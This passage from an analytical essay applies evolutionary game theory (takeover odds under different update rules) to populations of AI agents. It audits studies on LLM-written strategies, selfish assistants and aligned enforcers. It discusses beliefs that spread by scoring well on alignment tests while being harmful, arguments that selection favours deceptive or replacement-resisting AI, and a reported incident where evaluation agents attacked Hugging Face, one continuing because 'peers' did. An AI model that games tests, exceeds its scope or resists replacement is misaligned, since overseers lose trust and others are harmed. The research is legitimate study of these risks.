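τ = Σₖ Σₗ [φ(l)/T⁺(l)] × γ(l+1)γ(l+2)⋯γ(k)

Here k runs from 1 to N − 1 and l from 1 to k. The product equals one when l = k, and φ(l) is the probability of takeover from l members. Halving every chance of change doubles τ.

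When payoffs make no difference, an agent under the Fermi process copies its role model only half the time, so the number of misaligned agents changes half as often as under the Moran process. *Universality of weak selection*, by Wu and colleagues, gives average takeover times of N(N − 1) updates for the Moran process and 2N(N − 1) for the Fermi process, or 9,900 and 19,800 for a hundred agents, if an agent can draw itself as its role model. Because these times are measured in updates, an organisation that used the Fermi process and made twice as many comparisons per day would cancel the difference. When payoffs matter, the Fermi time is no longer exactly twice the Moran time, even with exponential fitness.

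For any rule that changes one agent at a time, a successful takeover by a lone misaligned agent takes the same average time as one by a lone aligned agent in the same game. Antal and Scheuring prove this in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* by reversing each possible path between an all-aligned and an all-misaligned population. Takeovers by the less favoured type are rarer but no slower, so an evaluator can't tell which type selection favours from the average length of completed takeovers.

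A type that always has an advantage can take longer to spread than a neutral one. Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes*, found this in a population of twenty where the mutants' advantage shrank as their number grew. Selection makes a takeover more likely, but some of the extra takeovers are slow because mutants that fall back to a few members sometimes recover instead of dying out. They then have to spread again through counts at which they have little advantage. In a simpler version, where the advantage stopped suddenly at a certain count, the delay could reach 400 percent. Slow growth is therefore weak evidence that selection doesn't favour a type.

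### Coexistence without takeover

Takeovers are slowest when each type does better while rare. Antal and Scheuring find that the takeover time then grows exponentially with population size N, whereas it grows roughly as N ln N if at least one type can resist invasion by the other.

Suppose some of the company's hundred coding agents claim credit for others' work. A single credit-taker leads the honest agents by 0.39 points. Each additional one reduces the lead by 0.01 because there is less honest work to claim, so the lead is zero at 40 credit-takers and negative beyond that. With β set to 1, we can compare the Fermi function with the matching exponential version of fitness-proportional selection.

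| | Pairwise comparison, Fermi function | Fitness-proportional, exponential fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Lone credit-taker's type takes over | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| It reaches 40 members | 31% | 31% |
| Average time from 40 members to disappearance | 1.8 million updates | 0.9 million updates |

The takeover odds are far below the neutral 1 in 100, but that alone doesn't make the company safe. Nearly one in three credit-takers starts a lineage that grows to about 40 agents and usually stays near that level. If the company updates one agent a minute, the type then lasts on average more than three years under pairwise comparison and more than a year and a half under fitness-proportional selection. With 200 agents and the same lead at each share of the population, it would last roughly 4,000 times as long.

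Starting with more credit-takers doesn't reveal the problem either. Even from 40 members, their chance of taking over is only about 1 in 14,000, so the odds look much as they would if honest agents were ahead at every count. In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza (2025) examine this mismatch in large populations under the Moran process and find that a stable mixture in the infinite-population model doesn't always show up in the takeover odds of the finite one. In games between pairs where each type does better when rare, the mixture shows up only if the balance point is at one half.

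Coexistence also makes the rare-mutation formula wrong even at quite low mutation rates. The formula gives credit-takers a long-run share of 0.005 percent. If one update in 10,000 produces a mutant, with equal chances in both directions, their actual long-run share is about 38 percent under either rule. It takes about 33,000 updates for a mutation in an honest population to lead to 40 credit-takers, but credit-takers then persist for far longer than that.

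An assessor can calculate this share without assuming that mutations are rare. The method is to include mutation in T⁺ and T⁻, so that the count can also leave 0 and N. If p(j) is the long-run share of time with j misaligned agents, each value follows from the previous one:

p(j + 1) = p(j) × T⁺(j)/T⁻(j + 1)

The assessor sets p(0) to 1, calculates each value in turn up to p(N), and divides them all by their total. The results give the average number of misaligned agents and the share of time their number exceeds any level the organisation considers dangerous.

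## Checking published safety conclusions against a change of rule

Most studies of AI populations report results for only one update rule. An assessor whose system copies agents by a different rule can often check whether the results still hold without rerunning the simulation, because the takeover odds depend only on the payoffs and the rule.

### A short audit

1. **Identify the update rule and the score scale.** Establish which agent the system copies, which it replaces, how many change at once and how scores become chances of copying. Record β together with its units.
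2. **Compare the two types at both ends.** Find the payoffs when there is one misaligned agent and when there is one aligned agent. If the same type is ahead at both ends of a game between pairs, it is ahead at every count, and both rules favour it.
3. **Recalculate the odds under the other rule for a range of β.** A sensible range starts where an agent follows a typical lead barely more than half the time, and ends where it almost always does.
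4. **Compare sign, size and long-run share.** Check whether a lone misaligned agent's odds are above 1/N, how large they are, and how common its type is in the long run. Repeat the last calculation with unequal mutation.

Without published payoffs, the last three steps are possible only when the model's structure shows which type is ahead.

### Strategies written by language models

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner earns nothing. For each style of prompt, a model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which ChatGPT-4o turned into code.

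Twelve agents then played 1,000-round matches against one another. For every match, each agent drew a new strategy of its own attitude. Selection was fitness-proportional, with fitness equal to total payoff, and a run ended when one attitude filled the population. Starting from four agents of each attitude, the aggressive type took over in 4 to 19 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33 percent expected without selection. When each action had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, the range was 15 to 37 percent.

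Results from two prompts given to ChatGPT-4o show why the audit's second step matters. With the basic prompt, an aggressive agent averaged 1.81 points per round against another aggressive agent and 2.09 against a cooperative one, while a cooperative agent averaged 1.55 and 3.00 against the same partners. Aggressive agents therefore score lower than cooperative ones until nine of the twelve agents are aggressive, and higher from then on. With the second prompt, which had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the averages were 2.20 and 2.57 for an aggressive agent and 2.53 and 2.99 for a cooperative one, so aggressive agents score lower however many there are.

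The table gives new calculations from these payoffs, not results from the paper. It leaves out the neutral type, which played almost exactly like the cooperative one. β is measured per point of average payoff per round. If payoffs had no effect on selection, the odds of takeover would be 8.3 percent for a lone agent and 67 percent for eight.

| Prompt and measure | Fitness-proportional, fitness = payoff | Fermi, β = 0.1 | Fermi, β = 1 | Fermi, β = 10 |
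|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: lone aggressive agent takes over | 2.8% | 6.6% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |
| Basic: lone cooperative agent takes over | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Basic: eight aggressive agents take over | 58% | 64% | 52% | 37% |
| Basic: aggressive type's long-run share | 25% | 43% | 6% | Below 0.1% |
| Rewritten: lone aggressive agent takes over | 3.6% | 6.8% | 0.7% | Below 0.1% |
| Rewritten: lone cooperative agent takes over | 15% | 10% | 28% | 95% |
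| Rewritten: eight aggressive agents take over | 49% | 62% | 26% | Below 0.1% |
| Rewritten: aggressive type's long-run share | 19% | 41% | 2% | Below 0.1% |

The published simulations comparable to the first column started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. The aggressive type took over in 66 percent of those runs with the basic prompt and 49 percent with rewriting. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about nine or ten points, so the two-type calculation is close enough to use.

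The main conclusion still holds when the rule changes. A lone aggressive agent's odds of taking over are below neutral in every column, and under the Fermi function this is true for any β above zero. The result is not obvious in advance for the basic prompt, because the aggressive type does better once it is common, but its early deficits are larger than its later gains.

A second claim, that the aggressive strategy from the basic prompt is evolutionarily stable, is less secure. Willis and colleagues base it on the strategy doing best against itself, but in a finite population, stability also requires that a lone cooperative agent have below-neutral odds of taking over. Those odds are 8.6 percent under fitness-proportional selection, slightly above neutral, so the aggressive population is not stable in this sense. Under the Fermi function it is unstable at β = 1 and stable at β = 10.

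Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment on four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with 500 runs per setting. From a balanced start without noise, the cooperative type won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral type in the other two. The same check is possible for all twelve because the paper prints their payoffs. In three combinations, all with Google's Gemini models, the aggressive type earns more than the cooperative type once it is common. But in those three too, its losses while rare outweigh its later gains, so in all twelve a lone aggressive agent among cooperative agents is less likely to take over, under either rule, than it would be if selection favoured neither type.

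An average payoff can hide such a reversal. For each combination, Zúñiga Bolívar averages each type's payoff across the three kinds of opponent, then divides the aggressive type's average by the cooperative type's. The highest ratio, 0.925, comes from a combination in which the aggressive type earns less than the cooperative type at every count. One of the three reversals has a ratio of only 0.822. In that combination, an aggressive agent earns 1.29 against an aggressive opponent, while a cooperative agent earns 0.99.

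When games included noise and the aggressive type started in the majority, it took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, exceeding the neutral rate of 67 percent in three combinations. The payoff table covers only games without noise, so these results cannot be recalculated in the same way.

In that study, each provider's model also turned its own strategies into code, so the results mixed strategic tendencies with coding ability. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, avoided this by using one model to code the strategies of four Chinese laboratories' models. From a balanced start with the basic prompt, the aggressive type took over in 1 percent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures are far below 33 percent, but the ranking of the laboratories depends on the exact sizes of such figures, and a rule based on payoff differences could rank them differently from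 one based on ratios.

### Users who adopt better-paid assistants

Willis and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users using pairwise comparison with the Fermi function, so the rule to check their conclusions against is fitness-proportional selection. The assistants, each with a Selfish or Collective attitude, play a public goods game, a collective risk game in which half the group must contribute to avert a disaster, and a common pool game in which players harvest a stock that can run out.

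Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game, and each simulation ran for 2,000 generations. About two or three mutations occur per generation, so no type stays extinct and the relevant measure is long-run share. Mutation between the attitudes is equally likely in both directions, so the Collective attitude would have a 50 percent share without selection. The table shows its average share at three selection intensities.

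| Game | Groups of 4: β = 0.25, 1, 4 | Groups of 64: β = 0.25, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 53%, 40%, 18% | 23%, 11%, 4% |
| Collective risk | 26%, 18%, 24% | 24%, 9%, 3% |
| Common pool | 61%, 56%, 12% | 36%, 19%, 6% |

The Selfish attitude has the majority in large groups at every β tested. In small groups, which attitude has the majority depends on β in two of the three games, so changing the rule could plausibly reverse those results.

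Fitness-proportional selection could be much stronger than any setting in the table. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. If fitness equalled payoff, an agent with a payoff of 0.2 would be twice as fit as one with 0.1, which corresponds to a β of about 6.9. For payoffs of 0.9 and 0.8, β would be only 1.2. The outcome would therefore depend on each type's payoff in each mixture, and the published tables do not give payoffs by type.

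A smaller Collective share also doesn't always mean a worse outcome. In the common pool game with groups of four, raising β from 0.25 to 4 cut the Collective share from 61 to 12 percent but raised welfare from 83 to 94 percent of the possible range. Gemini's strategies spread, and in small groups they managed the stock well even when the prompt asked for selfishness. An assessor who labelled every Selfish agent misaligned would miss this improvement in welfare.

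The 2026 result seems to contradict the cooperative tendency in the prisoner's dilemma studies. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the selection mechanism or the population size explains the difference. None of these studies ran both rules on the same agents, which would test this directly. The evidence so far suggests that the rule is not the main cause. In the recalculation above, changing only the rule did not make selection favour aggression. In the 2026 simulations, increasing only the group size cut the Collective share, from 40 to 11 percent in the public goods game. The games also differ, since a player in a two-person match can punish a defector by defecting, while a player in an anonymous group of 64 sees only how many others cooperated.

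### Aligned agents that refuse to trade with selfish ones

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether aligned agents can protect alignment by excluding others. In the model, each agent grows hops or barley and must trade with a grower of the other crop to make beer. Each then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in winning new farms. Giving beer away slows an agent's growth, so selection works against giving unless the other agents respond.

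The aligned type, called a norm enforcer, gives a share s of its beer to humans and trades only with its own kind. Selfish agents keep all their beer and accept any partner. When a share u of the population is selfish, a selfish agent has fitness u, because only other selfish agents will trade with it. An enforcer has fitness (1 − s)(1 − u). If s is one half, enforcers have higher fitness as long as less than a third of the population is selfish.

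Chassang's analysis uses the Moran process, so its result follows from the general formula for takeover odds. With i selfish agents out of N, the ratio of losses to gains is (1 − s)(N − i)/i. The product of the first k ratios is (1 − s)ᵏ times the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. By the binomial theorem, 1 plus the sum of these products is (2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹. A lone selfish agent therefore takes over with probability 1/(2 − s)ᴺ⁻¹, and a lone enforcer with probability [(1 − s)/(2 − s)]ᴺ⁻¹.

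Enforcers drive out any small group of selfish agents in an infinite population, but they fail in a finite one with repeated mutation because a selfish population is even harder to invade than one of enforcers. The next table compares Chassang's formulas for ten agents and s = 0.5 with new calculations for the Fermi function. The neutral odds of takeover are 10 percent.

| | Fitness-proportional, fitness = payoff | Fermi, β = 0.1 | Fermi, β = 1 | Fermi, β = 10 |
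|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone selfish agent takes over | 2.6% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| Lone enforcer takes over | 0.005% | 8.1% | 1.0% | Below 0.001% |
| Enforcers' long-run share | 0.2% | 44% | 9.5% | Below 0.001% |

The long-run conclusion holds under both rules. Under the Fermi function, the enforcers' share is 1/(1 + exp(βs(N − 1)/2)), which is below one half at every β above zero and shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The size of the effect differs greatly, though. A small population could stay mostly aligned for long periods under weak imitation, but hardly ever under the Moran process. The selfish mutant's advantage also changes sign, with odds slightly above neutral at β = 0.1 and below neutral in the other columns.

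Chassang's remedy is a pragmatic enforcer, which excludes selfish agents and shares with humans only when its own type has a large enough majority. While its type is in the minority, it trades with everyone and shares nothing, so its payoff equals a selfish agent's. If sharing begins only once exclusion lowers selfish agents' payoffs at least as much as sharing lowers pragmatic agents' payoffs, the pragmatic type's payoff is never below the selfish type's. The pragmatic type then fills the population at least half the time, provided mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions. Chassang proves this for the Moran process, and it also holds for pairwise comparison at any β because the pragmatic type's payoff is never the lower one.

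Unequal mutation makes this result depend on the rule. Suppose there are ten agents, and the pragmatic ones start refusing selfish partners when they number seven. They share nothing at seven, a quarter of their beer at eight and half at nine or more. In a new calculation with equal mutation, the population is fully pragmatic 97 percent of the time under fitness-proportional selection and 76 percent under the Fermi function with β = 1. If agents become selfish ten times as often as they become pragmatic, the figures fall to 76 and 24 percent, so the population is fully pragmatic most of the time only under fitness-proportional selection. Chassang regards equal mutation as optimistic because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

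The same paper reports simulations in which a language model, gpt-6-luna, made the decisions for 100 farms. Each agent followed a short written constitution and revised it after every round. The system replaced 40 farms per round, with new farms going to agents in proportion to their investment. Over 100 rounds and ten runs per constitution, humans received this share of the beer:

- 14 percent from altruists, who share but trade with anyone
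- 22 percent from agents that require their partners to share
- 27 percent from norm enforcers, who also require their partners to be selective
- 33 percent from pragmatic enforcers

Norm enforcers refused so many trades that humans received barely more beer in total than from the second group. Alignment declined over time under all four constitutions. The proof for pragmatic enforcers doesn't cover the simulated version, because that constitution required agents to share 30 percent even with selfish partners, which can leave them worse off than those partners. Because the simulations use 40 replacements at a time and frequent rewriting, neither standard formula gives the odds for them, so an assessor would have to rerun them with a different copying step.

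Misbehaviour may spread without whole agents being copied. Chassang discusses the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents shared techniques and interpretations of their task on a message board, and official accounts do not suggest that they made full copies of themselves. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning resembles following the majority more than it resembles either standard rule.

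### Deception that raises a score

In Eicher's simulations, deceptive beliefs can spread because softmax selection acts on a belief's alignment-test score, not on its true value. In the basic version, this score doesn't depend on what other models believe, so the higher-scoring model has the advantage however common it is, and either rule would favour it. A harmful belief that scores as well as a beneficial one is neutral relative to it, so which of the two spreads is a matter of chance under both rules.

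The correlation between score and true value affected the final share of deceptive beliefs much more than selection intensity did. With no correlation, the average share rose from a quarter to 35 percent, while with perfect correlation it ended at zero. Across the values of selection intensity (β) that Eicher tried, the final share stayed between 19 and 21 percent. This suggests that changing the strength of copying would change the speed but not the main result.

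When 10 percent of beliefs came from a deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32 percent. The 10 percent includes only beliefs drawn from that cluster, while the 32 percent includes every belief with a positive score and a negative value, even those from the neutral and beneficial clusters. Some of the apparent increase may therefore come from beliefs that already met the broader definition at the start.

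Eicher also tested evaluators who update their questions to target common deceptive beliefs. A belief's score then depends on how common it is, so its advantage could become a disadvantage. Updating the questions alone lowered the models' average true value. Combining the updates with mutation and better detection raised true value and cut the deceptive share by about nine percentage points, with no significant change in test scores. Without payoffs for different mixtures of beliefs, we cannot tell whether another selection rule would give the same result.

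Harris's conclusion about deception depends on stronger assumptions but needs less recalculation. It requires that fitness have an upper limit, that capability and deception add to fitness separately, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. It also requires that at least a fixed share of every program's descendants be "locked" copies, which only reproduce themselves. Locked copies preserve any high fitness that appears, so the population's average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, which requires both maximum capability and maximum deception.

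Replacing fitness with any continuous, increasing function of it doesn't change which program ranks highest, so the conclusion holds for both linear and exponential mappings. Harris doesn't prove it for pairwise comparison, but the highest-scoring locked copies would have the advantage there too. In a finite population, chance could still eliminate them before they became common.

The choice of mapping has more effect on which family of programs survives along the way. Suppose one family scores 2 in every generation and another alternates between 1 and 3.5. With fitness equal to score, two generations multiply the first family by 4 and the second by 3.5, so the steady family wins. With exponential fitness and β = 1, the multipliers are exp(4) and exp(4.5), so the alternating family wins. A program that accepts a lower score now to design better successors could therefore die out when fitness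 equals score but succeed when fitness is exponential.

### Sorting the conclusions

| Work | Should hold under either rule | May change | Cannot be judged from the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues (2025), Zúñiga Bolívar | Selection opposes a lone aggressive agent among cooperative ones, without noise | The size of the odds; whether a lone cooperative agent is favoured | Newer models with noise; the order of the Chinese laboratories |
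| Willis and colleagues (2026) | | Which attitude has the majority in small groups | Selfish majorities in large groups under fitness-proportional selection |
| Chassang | Norm enforcers lose in the long run; pragmatic ones hold at least half with equal mutation | Whether a lone selfish agent is favoured; pragmatic majorities with unequal mutation | Simulations with written constitutions |
| Eicher | Beliefs spread according to test score, not true value | Speed | The effect of adaptive tests |
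| Harris | Evolution maximises deception if it adds to fitness | Which family of programs survives | Odds in a finite population |

The audit also applies to evolutionary models of AI governance, in which developers choose whether to take safety precautions and regulators or users may respond. Many of these models use pairwise comparison with the Fermi function and assume rare mutations. Their agents are organisations and people rather than AI systems, so imitation is a reasonable starting point. But they often include three or more types, and the most common type can then change with β. A recommendation based on one value of β needs checking at other values, and with linear fitness, before anyone relies on it.

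### Does natural selection favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that the most successful AI agents will probably have traits that people don't want. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success, and AI systems can meet all three conditions. Competing companies and militaries have reason to prefer agents that act quickly and need little supervision. Agents that also deceive, acquire power or resist replacement may persist longer. The argument's strength is that it doesn't require anyone to intend this outcome, since developers who hold back lose ground to their competitors.

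Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that selection can be more or less Darwinian. When intelligent, far-sighted people direct more of it, there is less reason to expect AI systems to have the traits of wild animals. The paper compares AI development to domestication, in which breeders select for docility. Customers also want obedient products, so even a fiercely competitive market may reward agents that do what people ask. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

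The main disagreement is over whether selfish traits earn higher scores, and the choice of update rule cannot settle it. Either fitness-proportional selection or pairwise comparison could describe both a breeder and an unregulated market, and both rules spread the traits that score higher. In the terms used here, domestication is the claim that people reward obedience (payoffs) and correct bad behaviour more often than they cause it (mutations).

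The selection rule and its settings affect how much correction is enough. Suppose selfish agents score 10.1 and obedient ones 10 in a population of a hundred, whatever the mixture, and mutations are rare. Under pairwise comparison with β = 1, corrections must outnumber lapses by about 20,000 to one to keep the selfish type in the minority, the ratio found earlier for a lead of this size. With fitness equal to score, 2.7 to one is enough. This difference comes from the strength of selection, and a β of about 0.1 would remove it. A company that copies its best agents aggressively therefore has to make sure that the score doesn't reward selfishness, because occasional retraining will not compensate for even a small advantage. The rule can also determine whether a selfish type that does well only when common ever becomes common enough to benefit.

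The studies above offer some evidence about the scores themselves, and it partly supports each side. Aggressive strategies mostly did worse than cooperative ones in the two-player games, as Boudry and Friederich might expect of models that developers have trained to be cooperative. In large anonymous groups, selfish assistants prevailed although no one selected for selfishness, which is closer to Hendrycks's concern. Eicher's simulations show a weakness in the comparison with domestication, since a breeder who can observe only a test score may breed for the appearance of docility. If AI systems began to reproduce without supervision, people would no longer choose the score or the update rule, and an assessor would have to infer both from the agents' behaviour.
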